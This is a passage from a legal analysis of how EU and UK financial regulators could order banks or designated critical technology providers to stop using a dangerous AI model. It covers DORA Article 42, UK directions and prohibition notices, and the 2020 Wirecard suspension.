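The ordinary timetable also assumes that the authority waits for the provider's reply before it warns the bank. If it can send the warning earlier, the bank's 60 days can run at the same time as the provider's.

Several provisions suggest that the authority should wait. Under paragraph 8, it weighs the criteria for an order "upon receiving the reports" on what the provider has done. Most of these criteria concern the provider's non-compliance, which is hard to judge while the provider still has time to answer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/295* (2025), which adds detail to DORA, also requires each authority to assess how the provider's measures affect the banks it supervises, taking into account the Lead Overseer's view of whether those measures are adequate. The ESAs' guide puts this assessment before any follow-up under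 Article 42.

An earlier draft of the guidelines suggested the same. The ESAs' consultation paper *CP on draft Guidelines on oversight cooperation* (2023) defined when a provider had "not endorsed" a recommendation. The definition covered providers that promised to comply but did not do so adequately, gave insufficient reasons for refusing, or never answered. The Lead Overseer can establish these facts only after the provider has replied or missed its deadline. The draft used the definition to decide when authorities should report their warnings to the Lead Overseer, and did not make it a condition for sending a warning. The final guidelines dropped the definition.

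The case against waiting is that the warning depends on the bank's failures, not on the provider's reply, and the authority can tell the bank about the risks as soon as it has the recommendation. The phrase "upon receiving the reports" appears only in the paragraphs on consulting the cybersecurity authority and on taking the decision. According to the recitals of the delegated regulation, once the banks know about the risks, the Lead Overseer should follow the provider's progress while the competent authorities assess how exposed the banks are. The recitals do not require either task to finish before the other begins.

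This seems the better reading for the warning, but not for the order. An authority can warn a bank early but should normally have at least one report from the provider before it issues an order. It need not wait until the repair is finished, because interim progress reports count under the delegated regulation as well as final ones, and the Lead Overseer sets the dates for them. It also cannot be right that a provider can block the order by withholding its report, because Article 42 would then be hardest to use against the least cooperative companies.

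Warning the bank early saves a good deal of time, even if every other period stays at its normal length. Suppose the authority tells the bank about the risk on 7 June and gives it two weeks to respond. The authority finds the response inadequate and asks the Lead Overseer for an impact assessment, which takes another two weeks. The warning reaches the bank on 5 July, and its 60 days end on 3 September, day 88. The provider's reply was due four weeks earlier, so the authority can still take it into account.

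The next table combines the possible readings with the urgency provisions. In the table, each step by the Lead Overseer takes one day, as does telling the bank about the risk. An authority that does not wait for the provider gives the bank a week to respond before sending the formal warning. If the 60 days are only an upper limit, the bank gets one more week after the warning.

| Days from the final recommendation to the earliest order | Authority waits for a reply on day 60 | Authority does not wait for the reply |
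|---|---|---|
| The bank's 60 days are a waiting period | 60 + 1 + 1 + 60 = 122 | 1 + 7 + 1 + 60 = 69 |
| The bank's 60 days are a latest date | 60 + 1 + 1 + 7 = 69 | 1 + 7 + 1 + 7 = 16 |

The 16-day route is the weakest legally, because the authority would issue its order more than six weeks before the provider had to say whether it would cooperate, and perhaps without any report from the provider. A target of about 69 days is easier to defend because the provider's deadline to reply has passed by then. Counting from the draft recommendation adds 30 days to each figure if the provider uses all its time to comment. Even the fastest route then takes 46 days, and the bank may still need weeks or months after that to stop using the service safely.

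### When authorities act at different speeds

These figures apply to one authority and the banks it supervises. Suppose banks in three countries, each with its own national authority, use the same model. The first authority warns its banks on 3 September. The second asks its banks for more information and sends its warnings in October. The third decides that its banks have limited the model's use well enough and sends none. The model could be under an order in one country in November and in another in December, while banks in the third keep using it. The exit periods could also differ, since each authority decides how much time its banks need.

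Some of these differences would be justified, because authorities have to assess their banks' exposure in proportion to the risk. But treating similar banks differently is a problem, because a bank under an order loses a tool that its competitors keep.

If two or more authorities have taken or plan to take decisions about the same provider, the Lead Overseer should tell them about inconsistencies that could distort competition, under Guideline 12.3. It can ask the authorities for their assessments of the banks' exposure, particularly when a severe risk affects many banks in several countries. It can also explain its recommendation to an authority that asks for guidance and, in some cases, issue the non-binding opinions described earlier. If the Lead Overseer and an authority disagree about how to cooperate, the Lead Overseer can take the matter to the Oversight Forum, which gives its views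 and tries to help them agree. The guidelines set no deadline for this, and the Forum cannot impose an outcome.

Authorities tell the Lead Overseer about a planned warning before they tell the bank, so that such differences can be caught early. In their 2023 consultation, the ESAs considered having authorities report only after the warning, or only after the order, but rejected both options because the Lead Overseer's comments would come too late to influence the authority. Telling the Lead Overseer first can add as many as 10 working days in an ordinary case.

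The requirement that authorities act "only in agreement with the Lead Overseer" could cause a longer delay if it covers orders to banks. The 2023 draft would have limited that delay by treating the Lead Overseer's silence as agreement. The Lead Overseer would have had 30 calendar days to respond to an authority's list of measures planned for the year, and three working days to respond to any measure added later. The final guidelines do not treat silence as agreement or set a deadline for the Lead Overseer to respond, even when an authority is ready to act within days.

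## UK directions and prohibition notices

Chapter 3C of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England each direct a critical provider to stop a service. These directions can take effect the same day, whereas in the EU, issuing an order to banks within days of a recommendation depends on a contestable reading of Article 42. The same chapter lets each UK regulator publish a prohibition notice, which can end a provider's business with financial firms after the provider has broken a rule.

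A prohibition notice sounds like the stronger power, but a direction is faster, has fewer conditions and does not require a breach.

| | Direction | Prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The critical provider | The provider, financial firms or both |
| What must come first | Consultation with the other regulators; written notice with reasons | A breach by the provider; consultation; a warning notice and a decision notice |
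| Main test | Necessary or expedient for one of the regulator's objectives | Appropriate, desirable for an objective, and no threat to financial stability or confidence |
| Earliest effect | Immediately | About six weeks after the warning notice |
| Who can refer it to the Tribunal | The provider | The provider and affected firms |
| Publication | No duty to publish | Compulsory |

### What a regulator can order

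Under section 312N, a regulator can direct a critical provider to do or refrain from doing anything if the regulator considers this "necessary or expedient" for advancing one of its objectives. "Expedient" sets a low bar, since the direction only has to be a useful way of pursuing the objective. A direction can specify a method and a deadline, and can last for a fixed period or until the regulator revokes it.

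The regulators' objectives determine which harms justify a direction. The Bank of England has to protect the stability of the UK financial system. The PRA promotes the safety and soundness of the individual banks and insurers it supervises and helps protect insurance policyholders. The FCA protects consumers, the integrity of the financial system and competition. If an AI model used by several pension firms began giving customers bad advice without endangering any firm, the FCA could act to protect consumers, but the Bank would struggle to justify a direction. If the model instead approved fraudulent payments at one large bank, both the FCA and the PRA could act.

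According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the regulators may use formal powers, including directions, "at an early stage and not merely as a last resort", depending on how much risk the provider poses and whether they expect it to cooperate without an order. For example, they may order a provider to fix a risk that could cause harm. Directions may be especially useful just after a designation, when transitional periods still delay some of the regulators' rules.

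The regulators can give directions only to companies that the Treasury has designated, and the Treasury designates individual legal entities, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. The regulators could direct one of the four designated companies to stop offering a particular AI model to UK banks, even if a different company developed it. They could not order that developer to retrain the model or stop selling it directly to banks. They can demand information from other companies in a designated company's group, but cannot give them directions.

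AI developers may come under the regime later. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. HSF Kramer reports that after the first designations in July, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the government might at some point need to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of providers overall.

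### From notice to effect

A regulator must consult the other two before it uses any power in Chapter 3C. The Act makes no exception for emergencies, but it sets no minimum consultation period, so a phone call could be enough. The PRA is legally part of the Bank of England, so in practice only two organisations have to talk. The FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) sets up a standing forum whose members can take decisions for their own regulator. The regulators expect to use their powers by agreement in most cases, but each may still act alone, so a disagreement could delay a direction but not block it.

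The regulator then gives the provider a written notice containing the direction, the reasons for it and the reasons for its timing. The notice also sets a period for the provider to make representations and explains its right to refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the financial regulators' decisions. Every critical provider must supply a UK address for such documents, which makes it harder for a foreign company to cause delay by being hard to reach.

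By default, a direction takes effect only once the time for a challenge has passed and any challenge is over. The regulator can choose immediate effect or a fixed date instead, but only if it reasonably considers that timing necessary. This test is stricter than the one for giving the direction because the timing must be necessary, not just expedient, and the regulator's view must be reasonable. A regulator could easily meet the test for a model that was moving money without authorisation, but would have more difficulty if it had known about the flaw for months and done nothing.

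When a direction takes effect immediately, the provider makes its representations afterwards. The regulator must consider them and then tell the provider in writing whether it will keep, replace or revoke the direction, but the Act sets no deadline for this. The provider can also go to the Tribunal straight away. Section 312O does not suspend an immediate direction while the Tribunal considers it, but the Tribunal could probably order a suspension itself. A judgment published by The National Archives describes its similar power to suspend the effect of a decision notice until it has decided a case.

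Only the provider can refer a direction to the Tribunal, even if the direction cuts off a service that its customers depend on. To challenge a direction, a bank would have to apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the regulator acted lawfully.

### Immunity from damages

A provider that suddenly stops a service may breach its contracts with hundreds of customers. Section 312N gives the provider and its officers and staff immunity from damages for what the provider does, or fails to do, in accordance with certain directions. The immunity does not cover bad faith or a breach of section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act 1998.

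The provider gets this immunity only if the direction's purpose is to resolve or reduce a threat to the stability or integrity of the UK financial system. The regulator must state both this purpose and the immunity in the direction. An FCA direction about bad pension advice would probably not qualify, because its purpose would be to protect consumers. The provider would still have to obey it. If customers sued, the provider would have to rely on its contracts, which may excuse it when the law prevents it from supplying a service.

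A provider will comply more readily if it cannot be sued, so a regulator has some incentive to describe a borderline threat as a threat to the whole system. The regulator might then have to defend that description before the Tribunal.

A UK court would apply the immunity, but a foreign court might not, particularly if foreign law governed the contract. This could worry a developer whose customers in several countries use the same model, because a change made for UK banks might affect every customer.

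### What happens if the provider disobeys

The regulators cannot fine a critical provider. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the regulators' joint policy statement, records that two respondents to the FCA's consultation on enforcement raised concerns about this. The FCA answered that the Act provides no power to impose such fines.

A regulator can publish a censure or a prohibition notice against a company that disobeys it. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) lists ignoring a direction among the grounds for enforcement. A censure could embarrass a company that markets itself as reliable, but would not stop it from supplying the service.

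A court order may be another option. Better Regulation's *Critical third parties* (2023) reproduces part of the bill as it stood in March 2023, including an amendment to the Act's section on injunctions. This suggests legislators expected regulators to be able to ask a court to restrain a provider's breach. Defying a court is far riskier than defying a regulator that cannot impose fines, but an injunction would still be harder to enforce against a company with most of its staff and assets abroad.

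### Prohibition notices and the time they take

A regulator can publish a prohibition notice under section 312R if it considers that a provider has broken a requirement of Chapter 3C or the rules made under it. The notice can bar the provider from supplying financial firms, or bar firms from continuing to use its services or signing new contracts. It can instead set conditions on supply or use.

Supplying a dangerous model is not necessarily a breach. The regulators' rules cover subjects such as governance, cyber resilience, incident management and the handling of changes to a service. A developer that released a badly tested update might break them, but a developer could also follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model. In that case, the regulator could first direct the developer to withdraw the model. If the developer refused, that would be a breach, and the regulator could then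 issue a prohibition notice.

A notice may be more effective if it binds the banks. Violating a notice breaches a requirement of the Act, and the regulators can fine banks for this, but they cannot fine the provider. Banks would therefore have a strong reason to stop using the service, even if the provider wanted to keep supplying it.

The procedure is much slower than for a direction. The regulator must send a warning notice to the provider and to any firms the prohibition would apply to, and the Act gives them at least 14 days to respond. If the regulator still wants to proceed, it sends a decision notice. Under *Part IX Hearings and Appeals* of the Act, it must then wait until the time for a referral to the Tribunal has passed, which normally takes 28 days. Even if the regulator decides as soon as the responses are due, the shortest time from warning to publication is therefore:

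14 (responses) + 28 (time to refer) = 42 days

This does not include the investigation or any settlement talks. In its enforcement policy, the Bank of England (2024) normally allows 28 days' notice of the talks and another 28 days to hold them, which would bring the total to 98 days. Neither side has to negotiate, so a regulator that needed to act quickly could skip this stage. A settlement could also save time later if the provider gave up its right to go to the Tribunal.

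If someone refers the case to the Tribunal, the regulator must wait until the Tribunal has decided it and any appeal is over. The provider and firms that would have to obey the notice can all refer the case, so one bank might be able to delay the notice for everyone. Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal endorses view that could see third party references delay final* describes a related case in which the Tribunal thought that a third party's challenge should delay a final notice, even if the subject of the notice had not challenged it. The Tribunal had already found it lacked jurisdiction over the final notice, so its opinion was not decisive. The same reasoning could still let a bank that wanted to keep using a dangerous model delay the ban for all its competitors.

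A regulator could reduce this risk by addressing the notice only to the provider, but it could then no longer threaten banks with fines.

### Whether the stability condition defeats the power

Before publishing a prohibition notice, the regulator must be satisfied that the notice will not endanger the stability of the UK financial system or weaken confidence in it. This condition seems to make the power useless. The Treasury designates a provider as critical because a disruption of its services could have either effect, so banning the provider would appear to cause the same harm.

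The objection is convincing for a sudden and complete ban, which would stop all the provider's services to all its financial customers at once. A regulator could hardly be satisfied that this was safe unless circumstances had changed since the designation, for example because most banks had moved to other suppliers. The Treasury would then have reason to ask whether the provider was still critical.

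Other prohibitions can meet the condition because the tests for designation and prohibition are different. The Treasury considers whether a disruption *could* threaten the financial system, including a sudden outage at the worst possible time. The regulator considers what a particular notice *will* do, and it can choose the notice's timing and scope to prevent such an outage. A ban on new contracts would usually be safe because existing services keep running. A complete ban with two years' notice might also be safe if banks could realistically replace the service in that time.

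The regulators' policy relies on this flexibility. Under the Bank of England's enforcement policy, the regulator should consider whether other suppliers are available, whether firms need a transitional period to leave in an orderly way, and possible harm to any firm that uses the service. The policy therefore protects individual banks as well as the financial system. Five respondents to the FCA's consultation stressed the danger to firms and their customers, particularly from prohibitions, and the FCA accepted that firms might find it hard to obtain the service elsewhere. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022), the government's original plan for the regime, described prohibition as a last resort.

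A transitional period is less helpful if the service is already doing serious harm. Suppose an AI model has started to corrupt payment records at many banks, and switching it off would delay payments for a week. Most people would probably prefer the delay, but a week of late payments could damage confidence in the financial system. Read literally, the condition forbids the notice, because it covers only the effects of the notice, not the harm of leaving the model running.

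The regulator could reply that a notice does not threaten stability if the financial system would be in greater danger without it. That interpretation is sensible, and the Tribunal might accept it. But the provision does not include this comparison, so a provider or bank opposing the notice would have a reasonable case.

Publicity is a further difficulty, because the regulator must bring the notice to the attention of the public as well as the firms it binds. Even a well-planned ban on a model used for payments might alarm bank customers, and the condition protects confidence as well as stability.

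The stability condition also weakens the threat behind a direction. If banks cannot do without a provider, its managers can infer that a quick, complete ban would probably be unlawful. A provider with many competitors has more reason to fear a ban, but it is less likely to be critical.

### Notices limited to one product

Section 312R(3) lets a regulator treat different services and firms differently. The Bank of England's policy gives the example of restricting one service until the provider has resolved the regulator's concerns. This can avoid the stability problem, because the Treasury may designate a provider based on the combined importance of its services. Suppose 200 banks get data storage, databases and an AI model from the same cloud company. Losing all three could cause a crisis, but losing the model might only mean staff had to review documents by hand for a while. A regulator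 could reasonably conclude that banning the model would leave the financial system safe.

Limiting a notice to one product helps much less when the banks cannot do without that product. If they used the model to screen every payment and had no substitute, banning it could stop payments even though their data storage still worked. This is more likely with a specialist AI developer than with a cloud company, because the Treasury might have designated the developer for a single service.

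The regulator could then narrow the notice further. It might ban only the newest version of the model and let banks return to an earlier one, or let the model flag suspicious payments to staff but not block or approve them. It could also give more time to the few banks without a fallback. These options may not always work. For example, an earlier version may have the same flaw or no longer be available. If every version were dangerous and banks had no other way to process payments, even a narrow notice would probably fail the condition.

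### Using a direction instead of a prohibition

The stability condition does not apply to directions, so a regulator might be able to direct a provider to stop supplying a model even when it could not lawfully publish a prohibition notice with the same effect. It is uncertain whether a court would allow this.

A provider could argue that Parliament gave prohibitions special safeguards, including the need for a breach, the warning to firms and the stability condition. These safeguards would mean little if a regulator could avoid them by calling the same order a direction. Courts are often reluctant to let a public body use a general power to get around the limits on a more specific one.

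The regulator would answer that the two powers have different purposes. Section 312R is for disciplining providers after a breach, whereas section 312N lets regulators advance their objectives even if nobody has done anything wrong. Section 312N's phrase "refrain from doing anything" easily covers supplying a service. The immunity from damages also supports this reading because it covers a provider's inaction. A provider would most need that protection if a direction made it stop doing something its contracts required.

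The regulator has the stronger argument when a direction is temporary and issued in an emergency. A permanent order to stop serving the financial sector would look much more like a prohibition imposed without the safeguards that apply to prohibitions.

A regulator giving such a direction would still have to consider financial stability. The Bank of England, for example, must act to advance stability, so it could not justify a direction it expected to cause a worse crisis than the one it was meant to prevent. But it could weigh the harm of stopping the model against the harm of letting it run, which the condition on prohibition notices may not permit. For a model that is already damaging the financial system, a direction is therefore faster and easier to defend than a prohibition notice.

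### How far a direction could reach beyond finance

Section 312N does not expressly limit directions to services for financial firms, although other sections of Chapter 3C limit the regulators' rules and prohibition notices to those services. Read literally, section 312N would let a regulator order a developer to withdraw a model from all its customers if this was necessary or expedient for one of the regulator's objectives.

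The FCA has described oversight more narrowly, as limited to the resilience of services to UK financial firms. HM Treasury's 2022 plan also presented the powers as applying to important services for the financial sector. Neither statement changes the Act, but a company that received a wider direction would cite them. The regulators have agreed to act proportionately. An order that made hospitals stop using a model would be hard to justify as protection for banks if a narrower order could protect the banks equally well.

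Some effects on other customers are unavoidable. A developer may provide the same model to all its customers, so a direction to repair it for banks could change it for hospitals and software companies too. A court would probably accept this, because the order would still concern a service to financial firms.

A harder case is a model that criminals use to attack banks. The banks might not use the model for anything important, so removing it from their systems would achieve little. Ordering the developer to restrict it for all customers could protect the financial system much better. HSF Kramer notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in July 2026 that rapid advances in AI had increased cyber risks to financial stability. The wording of section 312N would support such a direction, but the regime's purpose would count against it, because Parliament created it to deal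 with failures in services to financial firms. The Treasury would also need to have designated the developer because of the services it provides to those firms.

The argument is much weaker if the danger has little to do with finance. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator could point out that an attack would also damage the financial system, but so would almost any disaster. A court would probably want a closer connection to finance, because accepting that reasoning would give financial regulators authority over nearly every serious risk from a designated company.

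### Coordination with the EU

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are critical providers in both the UK and the EU, so each side has an interest in knowing when the other plans to restrict them. The FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight* contains the text of the two sides' January 2026 agreement.

For providers that both sides have designated, the UK authorities should promptly tell the European authorities when they appoint investigators and when they have decided whether to censure the provider or publish a prohibition notice. The European authorities should tell the UK authorities when a provider is not following a recommendation, or when they impose a daily penalty or publicly name the provider under Article 42.

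The UK authorities promise more warning before a service is stopped than the European authorities do. They will use best endeavours to warn the European authorities before any decision equivalent to suspending a service or ending contracts, which should include a direction to stop supplying a model as well as a prohibition notice. The European authorities promise to share information about Article 42 orders as soon as practicable if the relevant competent authorities consent, but do not promise to share it in advance. This is probably because the three European authorities do not issue the orders themselves.

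Advance notice could help the EU authorities prepare for the effects on banks that use the same service in both the UK and the EU. But if a UK regulator gave an immediate direction, the notice might come only hours before it took effect. Under the memorandum, the authorities also aim to inform each other promptly in emergencies and coordinate their responses where appropriate.

None of these promises is legally binding, and an authority can refuse to cooperate if doing so would be unduly burdensome or against the public interest. The authorities also offer to help each other with uncooperative providers, but only those with headquarters in the EU or the UK, which may leave out companies run from the United States. Oracle's position is also unclear, because the EU and the UK designated different companies in its group. The notification arrangements do not cover a developer that neither side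 has designated.

### Whether anyone has used the powers

The Bank of England's web page on the regime, *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, links to the designations, rules and memoranda but mentions no direction or prohibition notice. The Bank last updated the page on 10 July 2026, three days before the first designations took effect, so it is not evidence of what the regulators have done since.

A regulator has to publish any prohibition notice, so one would be hard to miss. One is unlikely to have appeared by early December 2026, because a regulator would have had less than five months to find a breach, investigate it, send the warning and decision notices, and wait for the deadline for referring the case to the Tribunal to pass.

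A direction could more easily have gone unnoticed. Chapter 3C does not require regulators to publish directions, and under the Bank of England's policy they do not ordinarily announce investigations into providers. One of the four designated companies could have received a direction to repair a service and complied without its customers hearing about it. A direction to stop a widely used service would be much harder to keep quiet, because banks would notice as soon as it stopped.

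## Orders to a bank or payment firm under ordinary supervisory powers

Article 42 and the UK powers over critical providers can be used only once a provider has been designated, and no authority has designated OpenAI or Anthropic. A supervisor worried about one of their models today would have to use its general powers over the firms it supervises. It could order a bank to stop using the model, but it could not order the developer to do anything. In the UK, an order to a bank can take effect the same day.

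| | DORA, Article 50 | EU powers over banks | UK own-initiative requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | Any financial entity | Banks and some holding companies | Firms with permission under the 2000 Act; payment and e-money firms under similar rules |
| Trigger | A breach of DORA | A breach, a likely breach within 12 months, or unsound risk management | Failure to meet licence conditions, or action desirable for a regulator's objective |
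| Speed | No waiting period in DORA; national procedure applies | After a hearing, or before it in some emergencies | Immediately, if that is necessary |
| Appeal | National appeal | For ECB decisions, internal review and the EU courts; otherwise a national appeal | Upper Tribunal |

### Ending a breach of DORA

Under Article 50 of DORA, member states must let competent authorities order a financial entity to end conduct that breaches the Regulation. The authorities must also be able to require the "temporary or permanent cessation" of any practice they consider contrary to it.

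The authority has to find a duty that the bank has neglected, because using a dangerous model is not in itself a breach. DORA allows financial entities to contract only with ICT providers that meet appropriate information security standards. Contracts for critical or important functions must also include rights of access and audit, and a transition period during which the provider keeps supplying the service while the bank moves elsewhere. A bank that let a model approve payments under standard terms with none of these clauses would be in breach even if the model worked perfectly. Its supervisor could order it to stop using the model for payments until the contract included them.

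The case is harder if the bank has tested the model thoroughly, had staff check its output and negotiated every clause that DORA requires. The bank would then probably not be breaching any requirement, however dangerous the model was to people outside the bank.

Once there is a breach, Article 50 is much less demanding than Article 42. It does not require a recommendation or a 60-day notification, and the order need not be a last resort. National law sets the procedure, and in some countries the authority may have to apply to a court. The authority must give proper reasons for its order, and the bank has a right of appeal. DORA leaves it to national law whether an appeal suspends the order.

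When the authority chooses a measure, Article 51 also requires it to consider any losses the breach has caused to third parties, which the criteria in Article 42 do not mention. If a model had exposed customers' data, for example, the harm to those customers could justify a stricter order.

### Reducing risk at a bank

National supervisors in the EU also have powers under the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU's main law on bank supervision, that apply only to banks and some of their holding companies. The ECB has matching powers under Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013 over the banks it supervises directly, which include most euro area banks with assets above EUR 30 billion.

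Under Article 16 of that regulation, the ECB can act if a bank is breaching EU rules or if there is evidence that the bank is likely to breach them within 12 months. It can also act if a supervisory review shows that the bank's arrangements, capital and liquidity do not ensure sound management and coverage of its risks. This last ground is the most useful for halting an AI model because it does not require an actual or likely breach.

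The ECB can then restrict the bank's business or operations, or ask it to dispose of activities that pose "excessive risks" to its soundness. The wording is unclear on whether a restriction also needs an excessive risk. The ECB can avoid this question by using a separate power to require a bank to reduce the risk in its "activities, products and systems". The equivalent power in the Capital Requirements Directive expressly covers outsourced activities. A supervisor could therefore make a bank put staff in charge of decisions it had left to a model or, if no smaller change would be enough, stop using the model for those decisions.

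These powers protect the soundness of banks. They are suited to halting a model that corrupts a bank's records or exposes it to large losses, but not one that mainly endangers people outside the bank.

The ECB must normally hear the bank before it decides. Its procedural rules give the bank two weeks to comment in writing, which the ECB can cut to three working days in particular circumstances. It can issue a provisional decision and hear the bank afterwards only if urgent action is needed to prevent significant damage to the financial system. A flaw in a model that hundreds of banks use for payments could meet that condition, but the same flaw at one medium-sized bank probably would not, even if it were costing that bank's customers money every day.

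A bank has one month to ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to examine the decision, and the board must give its opinion within two months. The bank normally has to comply in the meantime, because the request suspends the decision only if the ECB's Governing Council agrees. The bank can also go to the EU courts. The Capital Requirements Directive also requires a right of appeal against national supervisors' decisions, but national law sets the details.

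The ECB can also coordinate action across smaller banks by giving national supervisors general instructions on using the Article 16 powers for whole categories of banks. Under Article 42 of DORA, by contrast, the Lead Overseer can offer only a non-binding opinion when competent authorities disagree. For euro area banks, the older banking law may therefore be a better route to a consistent response than DORA. The banking law does not cover insurers or payment firms, whose supervisors would have to use Article 50 of DORA or the laws for their own sectors.

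### Requirements at a UK regulator's own initiative

UK regulators can act on weaker grounds, without having to show that a firm has broken a rule. Under section 55L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the FCA can impose a requirement on a firm that is failing, or likely to fail, the conditions of its licence. It can also do so if this is "desirable" to advance one of its operational objectives, such as protecting consumers. Section 55M gives the PRA the same power over the banks and insurers it authorises, for its own objectives.

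A requirement can make a firm take a specified action or refrain from one, and under section 55N it can extend to activities that are not regulated. This matters for AI because using a model is not a regulated activity. A regulator could forbid a bank to let a model approve payments, or forbid it to use the model at all, even to write internal software. It could also start with a milder requirement, such as regular reports on the model's errors, similar to the FCA Handbook's example of regular reports on matters such as customer complaints.

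The PRA must consult the FCA before it imposes a requirement. The FCA has to consult the PRA only if the PRA authorises the firm or another company in its group. The Act sets no minimum period for either consultation.

Section 55Y of *Permission to carry on regulated activities* (2018), the part of the Act on firms' licences, allows a requirement to take effect immediately, on a set date, or once the matter is no longer open to review. The regulator can choose either of the first two only if it reasonably considers that timing necessary, which is also the test for an immediate direction to a critical provider. The firm can make representations and refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, but an immediate requirement stays in force meanwhile unless the regulator withdraws it or the Tribunal suspends it. If the Tribunal finds the regulator was wrong, it sends the matter back for a new decision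 rather than substituting its own.

A firm can wait months for an answer to its representations. Restrictions on VS1, a payment firm, took effect immediately on 23 July 2019, according to the FCA's *Second Supervisory Notice* to the firm. After considering VS1's objections, the FCA decided on 10 October, 79 days later, to keep the restrictions. It had imposed them under the separate regulations for payment firms, but the procedure is similar.

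The FCA uses immediate requirements fairly often against small payment companies. It imposed them on Paywiser in its *First Supervisory Notice* (2025) of 7 October, on BeAccount in its *First Supervisory Notice* (2025) of 17 December, and on Sendsii in its *First Supervisory Notice* (2026) of 22 January. These cases show that the procedure works quickly, but none of the firms was comparable to a large bank, where a sudden stop could do far more damage.

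A requirement binds only the firm that receives it. If 200 banks used the same model, the regulators would have to issue 200 requirements, and each bank could challenge its own. A prohibition notice could bind all the banks at once, but the regulators could avoid the conditions attached to a notice by issuing separate requirements. A bank might object that they were avoiding those conditions, but its case would be fairly weak because the regulators would have to justify each requirement separately.

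A bank ordered to stop using an AI model may also face a contract claim from the developer. When a regulator freezes a firm's assets, section 55P protects the firm's bank from a contract claim for refusing to pay out the money, but sections 55L to 55N contain no similar protection for a bank that stops using a model. A bank that pays only for what it uses may lose little, but one that has promised a minimum annual payment might still owe it.

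### Whether Article 42 limits the general powers

The EU's general powers would be less useful if supervisors had to follow Article 42 whenever a technology provider was the source of the risk. Article 42 does not apply to an undesignated developer that sells directly to banks, so it does not conflict with the general powers in that case. The recitals to DORA also leave member states free to oversee undesignated providers that are important nationally.

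The position is less clear if the bank gets the same model through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft, which are critical providers. An order to stop using the model on a cloud company's platform arguably concerns that company, even if the flaw is in the model, so it may require the Lead Overseer's agreement. A supervisor might therefore need that agreement for one bank but not for another that uses the same model for the same task.

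Article 42 has the most effect when the provider is critical and the Lead Overseer has already made a recommendation about the risk. A bank would argue that the article's safeguards would achieve little if its supervisor could issue the same order under Article 50. The phrase "in accordance with Article 50" in Article 42(6) gives this argument some support, because it suggests that Article 42 sets the conditions for one use of the general powers.

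The supervisor could answer that oversight of providers does not replace its own supervision of banks, as the EBA's *DORA oversight* page confirms. A bank that ignores the risks in a recommendation also breaches Article 42(3), so Article 50 applies. The ECB could also point out that its powers over banks come from a separate regulation.

Both arguments have some merit, and a sensible test is whether the bank can comply with the order on its own. Suppose a supervisor bars a bank from using a model for payments until the bank has trained staff to check the results. The bank can do this without the developer, so the order corrects the bank's own risk management and Article 50 should be enough. If the supervisor instead bars the model until the developer repairs it, the order is almost exactly the suspension that Article 42 describes. In that case, a supervisor that skipped the notification would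 risk losing an appeal.

Designation is supposed to give supervisors more control over an important provider, but oddly, it may also give the provider's customers more protection against a sudden order. A supervisor might be able to stop a bank from using a developer's model within days if the developer is undesignated, but need months once it has been designated.

### Stopping Wirecard Card Solutions

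The FCA's action against Wirecard Card Solutions in June 2020 shows how quickly an ordinary supervisory order can affect other companies' customers. The firm was the UK arm of the German payments group Wirecard AG. According to Osborne Clarke's *Stronger regulation lessons learned from Wirecard* (2022), it dated from 2016, when the group bought Newcastle Building Society's prepaid card business. It issued e-money, a prepaid balance that customers can spend by card or transfer. Other companies offered its cards and accounts under their own brands.

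In mid-June, news broke that EUR 1.9 billion was missing from the German parent's accounts. According to the FCA's *Requirements Have Been Imposed On Wirecard's Authorisation* (2020), from 19 June the UK firm could not pay out or reduce the money it held for customers except on their instructions, so customers could go on spending. Customers lost access to their money on Friday 26 June, when the FCA ordered the firm to stop all regulated activities, not to dispose of any assets or funds, and to tell its customers.

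*Wirecard Card Solutions Limited* (2020), from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, identifies the legal basis for the FCA's orders as regulation 11(1) of the Electronic Money Regulations 2011. The FCA used this power instead of section 55L because e-money firms have a separate kind of authorisation. The two powers are very similar, and the FCA calls orders under either one own-initiative requirements. The orders restricted the firm's authorisation but did not cancel it, although Horne's *Wirecard customers get access to money after collapse* (2020) reported that the FCA had revoked the licence.

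The FCA's stated aim was to protect customers' money. E-money firms must keep this money in bank accounts, separate from their own funds, but the UK's compensation scheme for failed financial firms does not cover e-money. If the money had disappeared, customers might have had no way to recover it. In its public statement, the FCA did not explain why the narrower restrictions of 19 June were no longer enough.

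### The customers of other firms

The order affected people who may never have heard of Wirecard. *Wirecard UK unlocks customers’ cash* (Lunn, 2020) named Pockit, Anna Money, Dozens and FairFX among the companies whose customers lost access to their money, and reported that some people whose salaries went into the affected accounts could not pay for essentials. Customers of the banking app U had the same problem. CoinGeek (2020) reported that cryptocurrency card companies, including TenX and Cryptopay, restored their cards after the ban ended. Some of the cards were used elsewhere in Europe, because Wirecard served the whole European Economic Area from the UK.

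Horne wrote that thousands of people could not reach their money, but ATM Marketplace's *FCA lifts restrictions off Wirecard accounts* (2020) put the number of frozen apps and card accounts in the millions. The larger figure may include many accounts that nobody tried to use that weekend.

Some of those affected relied on state benefits, which the Department for Work and Pensions paid into Pockit and similar accounts. Which?'s *Wirecard goes bust* reported that the department's phone lines were closed that weekend, when people needed another way to get their money. The FCA worked with the department, the Treasury and the Home Office over the weekend to help people in financial distress.

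On Monday 29 June, the FCA gave written consent for Wirecard to resume its services. According to the FCA's *Wirecard can resume regulated activity* (2020), the restriction ended at 00:01 on Tuesday 30 June, so the full suspension had lasted between three and four days. Visa's *Statement on Wirecard Card Solutions Ltd* (2020) confirmed that it resumed authorising Wirecard payments that day. FinTech Futures' *FCA lifts restrictions on Wirecard Card Solutions* reported Wirecard's warning that some card programmes might take longer to recover. The FCA still restricted where the firm could hold customers' money and whether it could transfer its own assets.

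### Halting a firm that others are built on

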